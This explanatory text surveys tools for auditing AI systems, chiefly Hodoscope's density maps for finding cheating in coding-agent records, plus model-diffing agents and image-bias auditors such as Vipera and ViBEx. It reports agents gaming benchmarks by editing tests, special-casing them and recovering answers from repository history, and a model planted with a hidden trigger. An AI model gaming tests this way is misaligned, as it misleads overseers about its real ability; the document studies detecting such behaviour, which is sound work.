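f(p) = (1/n) × Σ e^(−dᵢ² / 2h²) / (2πh²)

where h is the width of the mounds. Dividing by n makes groups of different sizes comparable. The density difference for a group g is its own density minus the mean density of the other groups. With K groups in all,

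Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ f_g′(p)

where the sum runs over every group g′ except g.

Suppose three models, A, B and C, attempted the same tasks, and their densities at one point are 0.08, 0.01 and 0.03. The density difference for each model is its own density minus the average of the other two. For A it is 0.08 − (0.01 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.06, for B it is 0.01 − 0.055 = −0.045, and for C it is 0.03 − 0.045 = −0.015. The three differences always add up to zero. When the auditor picks a group, Hodoscope colours the map red where that group's difference is positive and blue where it is negative. If all three models had a density of 0.08, every difference would be zero, whether the behaviour was reading a file or cheating.

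A behaviour can show up without being common, but not if it is very rare. For a group of 4,006 actions, Hodoscope's rule makes each mound about 0.2 of the map's standard deviation wide. If 79 of those actions (2%) lie at nearly the same spot, the density there is about 0.08. This matches the group's average density if its dots fill a round map evenly, so the cluster will stand out wherever the other groups have few dots. Five actions at one spot reach a density of only about 0.005. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour confined to a few runs may form no visible cluster.

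### Choosing what to read next

An auditor can click on red regions in any order, and Hodoscope can also rank the actions for reading. The method, density-weighted sampling, starts with the action that has the highest density difference. After that, it gives every unread action a score:

score = w × d

Here d is the distance on the map to the nearest action already chosen, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the density difference. The largest difference gets a weight of 1, a difference of zero gets 0.1, and negative differences get less than 0.1.

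Suppose the auditor has read one action in a bright red cluster. Action P is in the same cluster, with a weight of 0.9 and a distance of 0.3, so it scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Action Q is in an ordinary region far away, with a weight of 0.1 and a distance of 2, so it scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.20, and the auditor reads P first. If the next unread action in the cluster also has a weight of 0.9 but is only 0.1 from an action already chosen, it scores 0.09, so the auditor reads Q next. The auditor therefore gets a second example from the suspicious cluster before moving elsewhere. Ranking by weight alone would keep the auditor in the reddest clusters, while ranking by distance alone would send them to outlying dots, even ordinary ones.

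In the documentation for *Hodoscope*, the developers recommend the interactive map over the ranked list for human exploration. However, their measurements test the list.

### The benchmark flaw and two rediscoveries

Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on three sets of records with over 63,000 actions in total. One set came from Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a real software project. The researchers compared 15 models, and one cluster was red only for MiniMax-M2.5. When they opened the actions in that cluster, they saw that agents had recovered answers left in the repository's history, a flaw nobody had reported before.

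The records came from OpenHands, an organisation that ranks models on coding tasks. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) describes the repair, which removed access to the history. MiniMax-M2.5's score then fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its runtime rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models each lost about 12.5 points. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, and the others lost two each. Bad luck on the second run could partly explain a loss of two tasks, and one of the four, DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner, finished faster after the repair. Luck is a much less likely explanation for MiniMax-M2.5, which lost five tasks and took almost four times as long.

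The other two sets contained known problems. ImpossibleBench gives agents coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions. Several clusters stood out, including one where GPT-5 had edited the tests and another where it had written special cases to satisfy them. The third set came from SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real software faults. The model iQuest-Coder-V1 had been able to find future fixes in the repository's history, and the map showed a cluster of these lookups that made up 2% of its actions. In each investigation, the researchers spent under ten minutes and opened at most 12 actions.

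### How much reading the ranking saves

To measure how much reading the method saves, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules that pick out clear cases of cheating, such as an edit to a test file. They then counted how many actions a reviewer would read, in ranked order, before reaching the first such case. They ran every version of the method ten times on random halves of the data, with a new map each time. The table shows the average position of the first confirmed case, so lower is better.

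| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the group under review | 940 | 26,375 | 4,006 |
| Share that match the cheating rule | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| **Full Hodoscope ranking** | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Distance only | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Outlier detection | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

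The random results roughly match the expected values. If m of N actions are cases of cheating, the first one in a random order comes on average at position (N + 1) / (m + 1), which gives about 6, 89 and 30. There was little room to improve on random order for Commit0, where more than one action in six was a case of cheating.

Comparing groups is the central idea of the tool, but it made a large difference on only one of the three sets. Without it, the tool favours the places where the group under review is most crowded. This worked nearly as well on Commit0 and SWE-bench, presumably because the cheating formed dense clusters. On ImpossibleBench, the average position was 4 with the comparison and 62 without it, though the latter had a standard deviation of 72, so some runs did far better than others. Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench, and the team had adjusted the instructions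 for summaries using actions from it. None of those actions involved cheating, but this is still the set on which the tool was most likely to do well.

Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where the first case moved from position 3 to 31 without them. The choice of models mattered little, as an older, weaker pair for summaries and embeddings gave positions of 2, 2 and 4. The standard models cost about $35 for the 11,855 actions in the SWE-bench set, or 0.3 cents each. Outlier detection did badly on SWE-bench even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose its best setting. It flags actions that fit none of the other groups' clusters, so it can't distinguish a one-off oddity from a repeated pattern.

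These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises cheating on sight. The first 20 actions in the ranking included an average of 5.6 confirmed cases on Commit0 but only 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench, so a reviewer might see a single example and take it for ordinary work. Zhong and colleagues showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step" and saw the problem only after they described the known exploit. A person could make the same mistake. The researchers did all the reviewing themselves, and although they describe their rediscoveries as blind, they were specialists in this kind of cheating. The study therefore shows that the ranking puts the right actions near the top, but not how often an ordinary auditor would spot them.

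### Shared behaviour and chance differences

The map doesn't show a problem that all groups share, and one shared by only some of them looks fainter. With 15 groups, if 4 of the other 14 cheat as often as the group under review, the density difference is 4/14, or 29%, smaller than if none of them cheated.

The auditor's choice of groups determines what the map can reveal. If every model cheats on one benchmark, comparing models on it won't expose the cheating, but comparing one model's behaviour across several benchmarks might. Hodoscope can group actions by model, task, score or any other recorded field, so an auditor can try several comparisons on the same records. If the records come from one model on one task and have no other field to split them by, the auditor has nothing to compare and can only look for dense clusters.

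Many differences are harmless. For example, one model may prefer a different way of finding bugs. Reviewers using Hodoscope must judge for themselves whether a difference matters. Some differences may also be due to chance in the sample. Zhong and colleagues call the density difference a visual guide, not a statistical test, and a viewer who scans a large map for red patches is in effect testing many hypotheses at once.

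Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, add the missing test but do not draw a map. They compare a model before and after a modification. They group related prompts, and for each group a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and describes a possible difference between the two versions. Another model then scores replies to prompts not used to form that description, without being told which version wrote each reply. The proposed difference passes if the scores separate the two versions better than chance.

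With 135 proposals and a 5% threshold, about seven would pass by luck even if the versions were identical. Pope and colleagues therefore apply a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the proposals that pass to 5%. On one collection of prompts, about 108 of the 135 proposals passed for a model that had been extensively retrained in step-by-step reasoning, and 41 passed for a model with a narrower edit to its knowledge. An auditor with a map could also guard against chance findings by drawing the map from half of the records and counting the suspicious behaviour in the other half.

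### Tools that start from a question

Other tools for reading agents' records usually expect the auditor to know what to look for. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built Inspect Scout with Meridian Labs to run "scanners" over thousands of records. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, a scanner can be a language model or a fixed text pattern, and users can check it against examples that people have labelled. The ready-made scanners look for refusals, failed commands and signs that a model has detected that it is being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* sets out seven steps, in which the user starts with the purpose of the analysis, reads some records and turns the question into concrete signals before building a scanner.

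Searching records with language models suits problems that auditors already know to look for. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched for cheating this way because it had run too many evaluations for people to read every record.

Docent, made by the research lab Transluce, also began as a tool that relied on the user's questions. According to Transluce's *Search and clustering*, the user describes a behaviour, a language model looks for it in every record, and the tool groups the results. Zhong and colleagues contrast Hodoscope with both tools on this point. The contrast is weaker now because Transluce has added an agent that accepts requests as broad as finding the main reasons for failure. Docent can also compare groups. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the software selects tasks on which one model did worse than another, and a language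 model then describes how the failed and successful attempts differ. A coding agent writes the plan, and the user can read each step and choose to approve it before it runs.

An auditor can use a map first and a scanner afterwards, and Hodoscope reads files from both Docent and Inspect, the platform Inspect Scout is built on. Zhong and colleagues tested this sequence by adding six examples of cheating from their map to the instructions of a language model that judged whole records. They measured the chance that the judge rates a random cheating record as more suspicious than a random honest one. With the examples, this chance rose from 62% to 68% for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 97% to 93% for the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest records, the share of cheating records GPT-5.4-mini caught fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the examples made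 it focus on those tricks. An auditor who turns a finding into an automatic check should therefore test the check with and without the examples.

### Agents that search for differences

Hodoscope can compare only records that somebody has already collected. Google DeepMind instead built an agent that writes its own prompts. For up to ten rounds, the agent sends prompts to two models and receives up to five replies per prompt from each. It is instructed to assume the models are identical until the evidence shows otherwise, and to report either a well-tested difference or none. The researchers ran it 50 times for each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

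It found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when refusing to explain how to make weapons, even when nobody had mentioned self-harm, while Gemini 3 Pro did not. It also found that when asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne.

The researchers also tested the agent on differences they had planted. In one test, a model had a hidden instruction to reply in French whenever the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent was generally better at finding the strange behaviour than at working out what triggered it. When the two models were identical, it seldom reported a difference.

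Google DeepMind's experiments also provide better evidence than Hodoscope's that comparison itself helps. The researchers planted subtle changes in a model, such as making replies about 10% longer or indenting code by two spaces instead of four. They then asked two nearly identical agents to find the changes, one with access to both the original and altered models and one with access to only the altered model. The agent with both models did better in almost every case, since the other had no way of knowing what was normal. In one run, the agent with one model missed the indentation change and reported that the model reused the same few character names in its stories, which may well have been true but was not the planted change.

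Comparison still failed on a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. The agent found many genuine differences, such as shorter replies with less formatting, but not this one. The method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) also missed it. This method sends the same 1,000 real user prompts to two models, has a language model list the differences between each pair of replies, and groups the lists by embedding. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues later established that the model had never expressed its assumption in its replies to those prompts. Google DeepMind blames the model's training, which had also produced changes that were easier to notice. That may be so, but training a commercial model also changes many things at once, so an auditor looking for one hidden change would face the same difficulty.

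Methods that read only outputs can't find a difference that never reaches the outputs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead compares the internal workings of two models, and presents this as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns", which other tests must then confirm. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes an experiment that gave automated auditors of coding agents different resources, such as a body of code to consult, and found that these resources could affect what the auditors drew out of the target model.

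### What a picture adds

An auditor may not need a map if an agent can write prompts, compare replies and report in plain words, but one reason to keep it is that the agent chooses what to report. Google DeepMind's 50 runs produced nearly 50 findings for each pair of models, and the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the three most interesting. A problem that the language model treats as routine, as Claude did with the recovered answers, may never reach a person this way. On a map, a person can open any cluster, including ones that no model has flagged. The map can also hide problems, because a language model wrote the summaries behind it. If a behaviour differs only in details that the summaries leave out, such as which files an agent opened, the dots will not separate.

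*Beyond One Output* (2026) tested another kind of picture, a branching diagram that merges many replies to one prompt, with shared wording forming a common path. In three experiments with participants recruited online, people were faster and more accurate with the diagram than with a plain list when judging which of two sets of replies was more varied. The list was better for questions about fine detail. This suggests using a picture to choose a region and a list to read what is in it.

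Jyu and colleagues tested a viewer that shows the steps in an agent's record as a diagram, with repeated actions merged. Five people searched for records with certain features, such as a command that the agent had run at least 20 times. They got 2 of 25 answers right with a text viewer and 21 of 25 with the diagrams. The gain is large, but everyone used the text viewer first, the tasks suited a visual search, and the participants knew exactly what to look for.

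Hodoscope is meant to help people find problems that nobody has described to them, but neither experiment asked people to do that. Zhong and colleagues compared their ranking with random order and outlier detection, and Google DeepMind compared its agent with another agent. In a direct test, researchers would plant problems in a set of records without telling the auditors about them, give the same records to one group with a map and another with an agent's report, and count how many problems each group found in an hour.

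## Trees that organise what to check

A tree starts with named topics, whereas a map groups similar outputs and the auditor has to work out what each region has in common. In an audit of pictures of doctors, one branch might be the doctor, with smaller branches for gender, age and clothing, and another might be the room. The auditor can see which branches already have results and where a branch is missing. If "age" appears under "doctor" but not under "patient", the auditor can check patients' ages next. A map wouldn't show this gap because it contains only outputs that have already been collected.

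The drawback of a tree is that it contains only what a person or a model has already named. A map can show a cluster of odd pictures before anyone has a word for what is odd about them.

AdaTest++, the tool that proposes new tests for text models, files those tests in a tree of topics. For image generators, Vipera uses a tree that lists the things that appear in the pictures, while ViBEx uses a tree of short phrases that the software joins into prompts.

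### Vipera's first prototype

Vipera's tree derives from the scene graph, a diagram of the objects in an image, their attributes and their relations. For a picture of a doctor examining a patient, "doctor", "patient" and "stethoscope" would be nodes, joined by labelled lines such as "examines" and "holds". "White coat" could be attached to the doctor as an attribute. Older software detected the objects first and predicted the relations with a separate module, as *SceneGraphVLM* (2026) explains. Many newer systems have a vision-language model write the whole graph at once.

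Huang and colleagues began by interviewing three PhD students, a postdoctoral researcher and a software engineer, all with auditing experience, to inform their design. The interviewees' most common method was "just looking at the images". Two also used models that can describe pictures, such as GPT-4 and LLaVA. One of the two estimated that this worked about 90% of the time, and the other said that only people could spot some faults, such as distorted hands.

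Each participant then audited Stable Diffusion 3 Medium for five minutes with a plain prototype, which had a prompt box and an image display, and for five more with a prototype that added a scene graph. They chose from four prompts, such as "A cinematic photo of a doctor", and examined 30 images. LLaVA generated a graph for each image, and the software merged identical nodes and drew each node as a circle sized by how many images contained it. Pointing at an attribute brought up a bar chart.

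Participants described the graph as a "check-list" that made them go through the images systematically instead of relying on intuition. One said that people miss a lot when they stare at 20 images. All five liked the circle sizes because they revealed objects that appeared in only a few pictures. But three found the dense graph too slow to go through, and two of them wanted to remove nodes with very few images, even though those nodes reveal rare objects.

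The study explains why auditors might want such a graph, but it is weak evidence that the graph helps them find more. All the participants used the plain prototype first, and the judgement that the graph exposed unnoticed oddities is based on their comments, not a count.

### How Vipera builds a tree

The finished version of Vipera replaces the dense graph with a small tree. After the auditor enters a prompt and the target model generates the images, the software takes four steps:

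1. It picks four images at random, or uses all of them if there are fewer than four.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts images, writes a tree for each one. The top level always consists of "foreground" and "background", and the objects go underneath.
3. The software merges the four trees and pools their leaves, the nodes at the ends of the branches.
4. If the pool has more than five leaves, the software keeps five at random.

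This gives a tree of about seven nodes. Huang and colleagues chose that size with Miller's law in mind, a rule of thumb that people can hold about seven items in memory at once. They chose four images because a larger sample would keep the auditor waiting, and random selection because it gives rare objects the same chance as common ones.

Only objects that reach the pool have the same chance of being kept. If an object appears in 10% of the target model's images, the chance that at least one of four images contains it is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%. If the pool has 12 leaves, each has a 5/12 chance of being kept, so the tree shows the object 0.34 × 5/12 = 14% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other objects, assuming Gemini never misses one.

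| Share of images with the object | Chance that it is in the sample | Chance that the tree shows it (12 leaves in the pool) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42% |
| 50% | 94% | 39% |
| 10% | 34% | 14% |
| 2% | 8% | 3% |

Because the tree shows only five of the 12 leaves in the pool, even an object in every picture is missing from the tree more than half the time. Two auditors who start from the same pool will on average have only about two leaves in common (5 × 5/12). Sampling more images would not help much by itself. With 30 images, an object with a 10% chance of appearing in each image would reach the pool 96% of the time, but the pool would also grow. If it grew to 40 leaves, the tree would show the object only 12% of the time. This fits an informal check by Huang and colleagues, who tried three and six images and saw no real change in the range of concepts. The limit of five leaves causes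 most of the omissions, and it exists because people found the dense graph tiring.

Huang and colleagues describe the tree as a lightweight starting point that the auditor will extend. That is fair if the auditor does extend it, but participants in the formative study treated the larger graph as a checklist, and the tree leaves out most of what an auditor using it that way would need to check.

Some of the leaves may also be wrong. *Scene Graph Thinking* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro checked 1,000 automatically built graphs and judged 94.5% of the nodes and 92.9% of the relations correct. Just over half of the faulty nodes had an attribute that did not match the picture. If Vipera's leaves were wrong as often as these nodes, and independently of one another, about one in four trees with five leaves would contain at least one wrong leaf (1 − 0.945⁵ ≈ 25%). The check did not measure how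 many objects the graphs left out, because listing everything in a picture is impractical. Huang and colleagues have not measured the accuracy of Vipera's trees, and they advise practitioners to measure it before relying on the trees.

A tree also records fewer relationships than a graph, because each node connects only to its parent and its children. It can list a doctor and a nurse under "foreground" but can't link them to each other. An auditor who wants to know whether the doctor usually stands while the nurse sits must think of that question and add it as a criterion.

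### Growing the tree

The auditor extends the tree by right-clicking a node and adding an object or an attribute. Attributes are always leaves, and each one is a criterion. When the auditor adds "gender" under "doctor", a labeller inside the tool assigns a value to each image, and the node displays the totals as a bar chart. The labeller receives the whole path from the top of the tree, so it treats "gender" under "doctor" separately from "gender" under "patient".

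Each node also has a scope, which sets the prompts or images it applies to. Suppose an auditor has generated 30 pictures of doctors and 30 of nurses. Without a scope, the labeller would label the doctor's gender in all 60, including the 30 pictures of nurses, which may not show a doctor. The auditor can limit the criterion to the doctor prompt and decide whether it should extend automatically to images generated later. Vipera can also copy criteria. If the auditor accepts a suggestion to replace "doctor" with "nurse" in the prompt, the software adds a "nurse" branch with the same attributes so the auditor can compare the two occupations.

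An earlier version had no scopes and applied every criterion to every image. Alongside the tree, Huang and colleagues included a scatterplot that grouped images by their labels, to see which display people preferred. Five people, two of whom had taken part in the formative study, audited Stable Diffusion XL with this version for 30 minutes. Most hardly looked at the scatterplot and worked mainly with the tree. One participant distrusted the clusters because they mixed criteria that were not worth comparing. Doctors and patients naturally move differently, for example, so a gap between them means little.

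Participants usually began with gender and race and later turned to details they had noticed, such as beards and clothing. One suspected from the start that the generator would misunderstand "mixed-double matches" and draw the wrong number of players, and added a criterion to count them. Only a few examined anything unrelated to people. Two said they lacked time, and two doubted that such features mattered.

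Most of the five participants said the tool made their audit more orderly and comprehensive, but three lacked confidence throughout, and two of them worried that the audit had no end. An auditor can always add another branch to the tree, and the tree doesn't show when they have checked enough.

### ViBEx: a tree that writes prompts

*Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues, 2025) describes ViBEx, short for Visual Bias Explorer, which has a tree that auditors use mainly to ask questions. The auditor chooses two anchor concepts to compare, such as "woman" and "man", and the target model generates 50 images of each. The auditor then adds test concepts, such as "smiling" or "wearing a suit", and the tool estimates whether each one better fits the images of women or of men.

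The software builds the text for each concept by joining the words along a branch of the tree, including the words on the connecting lines. For example, the top node, "picture", is joined to "person" by a line labelled "that shows a", and "person" is joined to "suit" by a line labelled "wearing a", which gives "picture that shows a person wearing a suit". A line labelled "has property" attaches an adjective, so "young" turns "person" into "young person". The auditor can select several branches at once to build a longer phrase, and can negate a concept by adding "no", as in "no hair".

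To score a concept, ViBEx uses CLIP, a model that computes embeddings for both pictures and text. CLIP's training pulls the embeddings of a picture and its caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. ViBEx takes the cosine similarity between an image embedding e_I and a text embedding e_T and rescales it:

s(I, T) = (e_I · e_T + 1) / 2

The result runs from 0 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, so a picture and a text at right angles score 0.5. The tool averages these scores over the 50 images of each anchor concept and puts the averages into Bayes' rule, a formula for reversing a conditional probability:

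P(c₁ | t) = P(t | c₁) × P(c₁) / P(t)

Here t is the test concept and c₁ is one anchor concept. P(t | c₁) is the average score for that anchor's images, and P(t) is the average over all 100 images. P(c₁) is 0.5 because the two sets are the same size.

Suppose the images of women have an average similarity of 0.62 to "smiling" and the images of men 0.58. The overall average is 0.60, so the value for women is 0.62 × 0.5 / 0.60 = 0.517 and the value for men is 0.483. Both would be 0.5 if there were no difference. Although these values are written as probabilities, 0.517 means only that the images of women are slightly closer to the word on average, not that 51.7% of the smiling people are women.

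The values stay close to 0.5 because CLIP's similarity scores cover only a small part of their scale. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) never saw a negative cosine similarity between a picture and a text, and their values generally ran from about 0 to 0.4. ViBEx uses a different version of CLIP. If its range is similar, the rescaled scores run from 0.5 to 0.7, and the most extreme bias value possible is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) = 0.583. In the example, 0.62 and 0.58 correspond to cosines of 0.24 and 0.16, a gap equal to a fifth of the usual range, so a shift of 0.017 can be substantial.

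ViBEx colours each test concept by its value, from grey at 0.5 towards the colour of one anchor or the other. Testing a concept takes one to two seconds because the tool only has to embed the new text. Generating images can take minutes, so ViBEx does most of it once, at the start, and lets the auditor try any number of concepts on the same 100 pictures. A strip plot places every picture along a line according to its similarity to the concept. It shows whether a slight rise in the average comes from a small change in all the pictures or a large change in a few. For "gray hair", the strip plot showed grey-haired people only among the men.

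### Asking the question the other way round

The queries described so far, which Eschner and colleagues call forward queries, depend on what the 100 pictures show. If none of them shows a person with dark skin, the tool still returns a value for "dark skin", but that value is meaningless. An inverse query deals with this by generating five new pictures from the test concept, such as "picture that shows a person with gray hair", and measuring whether each is closer to "man" or to "woman". For that prompt, all five were closer to "man".

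With only five images, a generator that drew men and women equally often would still draw all men or all women about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), so an auditor who runs 20 inverse queries should expect about one such result by chance.

Forward and inverse queries can also give different answers that are both correct. Suppose 30% of a generator's pictures of women and 10% of its pictures of men show bare shoulders. A forward query will link bare shoulders to women. Suppose the generator also draws a man nine times in ten when the prompt just mentions a person. Among 1,000 such pictures, 90 of the 900 men and 30 of the 100 women would have bare shoulders, so an inverse query would find that three quarters of the bare-shouldered people are men. The forward query compares pictures of women with pictures of men, while the inverse query also reflects how often each appears when the prompt leaves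 gender open.

### Nine people build trees

Eschner and colleagues first tested whether people could express their observations as a tree. Nine students and university employees, all with a background in computer science, looked at 100 images and added every bias they saw or suspected. Three participants compared women with men, three compared Latino with Caucasian people, and three compared pictures taken in Germany with pictures taken in Nigeria. The tool did not yet show coloured scores.

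The participants made 121 nodes, between 7 and 22 each. Two coders read the phrases these produced and found 44 problems, more than half of them from two participants. One had built a hierarchy that made sense as an outline but not as a sentence, and produced phrases such as "picture with classic architecture focus content". The other never changed the default "has property" label, which gave "picture of a formal wear person". Excluding these two participants, 78.7% of the phrases were correct, 13.5% had a faulty connection, and 7.8% had a faulty concept, such as a typing error.

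Errors in the prompts may not matter much. In tests that Eschner and colleagues call exploratory, Stable Diffusion 3 drew the same content from faulty prompts as from corrected ones, though sometimes at lower quality. CLIP's scores followed a similar pattern for both, but separated the anchor concepts less clearly when the prompts were faulty. Participants found it tiring to work out what phrase a node stood for, so the tool now displays the full phrase when the user points at the node.

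Most of the biases in these trees were obvious, such as beards for men and long hair for women. All three participants who compared Latino and Caucasian people also noticed a gender imbalance that earlier research had described.

### Four experts look for biases

Four experts in AI, media ethics and digital humanism then used the full tool on Stable Diffusion 3 in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Three of them compared women with men and listed 20 test concepts, two of which turned out to be balanced. They tested 16 with forward queries and four with inverse queries. Two experts compared Germany with Nigeria and listed four more concepts. They linked greenery and classic architecture to Germany, and sand-coloured tones and traditional clothing to Nigeria. Using a plot of two concepts, one expert saw that the traditional clothing appeared mostly on women.

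To check the 20 concepts about gender, Eschner and colleagues generated 50 new images for each and classified the faces with FairFace, a model trained on a racially balanced set of face photographs. The results supported all four inverse queries, as the generator tended to draw men for "person" and "happy" and women for "beautiful" and "dark skin". Support for the forward queries was weaker. Of the seven concepts that the forward queries had linked to women, the results clearly confirmed only "nurse", "long hair" and "bright colours", and not "naked shoulders", "bare skin", "Asian" or "young".

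Eschner and colleagues treat the unconfirmed results as likely false positives and suggest that the generator's general preference for men caused many of them. This is probably too harsh on the forward queries. The new images came from prompts that left gender open, so the check was a larger inverse query. As the example of bare shoulders shows, such a query can point to men even when the forward finding is true. For the same reason, the success of the four inverse queries mainly shows that five images gave the same answer as 50 in four cases. Some concepts also changed meaning, as when the experts used "young" for young adults and the generator drew children.

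The researchers found no earlier reports linking "beautiful", "dark skin" or "bright colours" to women in this generator's pictures. They also compared the experts' list with the output of TIBET, an automated tool that has a language model propose possible biases from the wording of a prompt. TIBET's proposals covered half of the 24 concepts on the list but were often generic, such as "age group" or "appearance", and missed "happy" and "bright colours". This comparison favours the experts because it counts only how many of their concepts TIBET proposed, and not how many of TIBET's they listed. For Nigeria, TIBET proposed economic conditions and the contrast between town and countryside. Neither is on the experts' list, although earlier research on older generators had linked Nigeria with poor economic conditions.

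Most of these results are now of little use for judging current image generators. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) audited 27 systems, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8, all far newer than Stable Diffusion XL and 3. Auditors still can't assume that the old biases have gone. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) analysed 8,000 images of people at work from four generations of Stable Diffusion and found no steady improvement. Stable Diffusion XL was more skewed towards men than the older version 1.5. A preliminary comparison did suggest that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 was less biased for four of five occupations. The studies of Vipera and ViBEx are more useful as evidence of what auditors notice when they use a tree.

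### When the measuring model is biased

ViBEx measures a generative model's bias using CLIP, which has biases of its own. Eschner and colleagues demonstrated this with photographs from the FairFace collection, choosing equal numbers of men and women among people labelled Latino and white. ViBEx should therefore have found no difference between the groups for "male", but it showed a slight lean towards the white group. The same concept showed a much stronger lean in Stable Diffusion 3's pictures, so the generator's bias was probably real, but part of the measured value came from CLIP. An auditor can use such a balanced set as a baseline and distrust any difference no larger than the one it shows.

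One baseline does not cover every kind of picture. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, measured gender bias in 29 versions of CLIP on a collection of photographs and on groups within it, such as sports scenes and people with guitars. The version with the fourth-lowest bias overall had the highest bias on the guitar pictures.

CLIP learns from captions on the web, and *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) points out that it therefore learns the biased associations they contain. This probably explains why, in one of the expert sessions, ViBEx linked "doctor" to men and "nurse" to women even though the 100 pictures showed neither doctors nor nurses. The 50 new images for each occupation later confirmed that Stable Diffusion 3 has this bias. The result was therefore correct, but an auditor who looked only at the coloured node would not have known that the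 original pictures did not support it.

CLIP can also misread a phrase. When the auditor tested "picture that shows a black person", the highest-scoring picture was a dark silhouette, and none of the 100 pictures showed a person with dark skin. Image generators make similar mistakes. Stable Diffusion 3 drew people with white paint on their faces when given the word "white", so the researchers used "Caucasian" instead.

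Images without a clear subject are a further problem, because CLIP returns a score for any image. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) labelled 6,000 generated images by hand and found that about one in eight showed no face, several people or somebody whose gender they couldn't determine. CLIP, used as a plain gender classifier, labelled all of these male or female. On clear images, it was right for 97% of the men and 90% of the women. If a generator drew equal numbers of each, those error rates alone would make it appear to draw 54% men.

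Eschner and colleagues tested CLIP in two simple cases, and it passed both. It scored men higher than women for beards, and its scores for "person" did not differ significantly between Latino and Caucasian people. These cases are much easier than the concepts the experts explored, such as "professional" or "happy". As a safeguard, ViBEx lets the auditor open the strip plot and look at the pictures, and all four experts consulted the plots.

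### What has no branch

A tree can make an audit look more complete than it is. In ViBEx, a grey node may mean that a concept is balanced between the two anchors or that it appears in none of the pictures. It may also hide a problem that both anchors share, since "thin" will be grey if a generator draws every woman and every man as thin. In Vipera, the top level consists of "foreground" and "background". Properties of the whole picture, such as its style or the camera angle, fit neither, so the auditor has to think of adding them.

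Filling in the missing branches takes work. ViBEx's pilot participants produced 13 nodes on average, and two of the nine never learned to build phrases the software could use. In Vipera's later controlled experiment, some of the 24 participants found the tree hard to learn, and two felt pressured by it.

Some findings do not fit on a branch. One of the ViBEx experts noticed, by looking through the images, that the pictures of men varied more in body type and framing than the pictures of women. A test concept can show whether pictures of men or women are closer to a phrase such as "muscular person", but an average similarity to one phrase can't capture how varied a set of images is.

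## Labels, counts and side-by-side comparison

An auditor can read a bar chart of image labels quickly, but the chart can mislead if the labeller makes mistakes or the sampled images do not represent what the model usually generates.

### From a criterion to a chart

Huang and colleagues illustrate labelling in Vipera with an imagined auditor who generates 15 images from the prompt "A cinematic photo of a doctor". After adding "gender" to the tree and setting its scope, the auditor can list the permitted values, here "male" and "female". GPT-5-mini must then label each image in the scope with one of these values. The resulting bar chart uses a different colour for each prompt.

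In the example, the chart shows that all 15 doctors are men. If the auditor adds pictures of nurses, they appear in a second colour beside the doctors. To compare the two groups fairly, the auditor needs to remember how many images each prompt produced, because 5 women among 15 doctors would be a larger share than 5 among 30 nurses.

The list of values the labeller may use affects the result. Without one, the labeller might call one doctor "male" and the next "middle-aged man", and the chart would split into bars that mean nearly the same thing. With only "male" and "female" on the list, the labeller has to choose one even for a surgeon behind a mask. Lyu and colleagues found many generated images like this, so a third value such as "unclear" is worth adding. One Vipera user found labelling without a list useful because unexpected values drew attention to unusual cases. An auditor could therefore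 label a few images without a list before settling on one.

### From a bar back to its images

Vipera links its charts and images. Pointing at a bar highlights the images it counts, and pointing at an image shows its labels and highlights the matching parts of the tree. The imagined auditor uses this to check a chart showing that some doctors have no stethoscope. Huang and colleagues added the links because the first prototype gave people statistics but no easy way to find the images behind them.

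An auditor who sees a wrong label can right-click the image and change it, or ask the labeller to try again. Changing the permitted values or the scope also starts a relabelling, which the auditor can apply to all the images or only to those whose label is no longer permitted or in scope. For example, if the auditor adds "unclear" to the permitted values, the narrower option would not relabel the masked surgeon, because "male" is still permitted.

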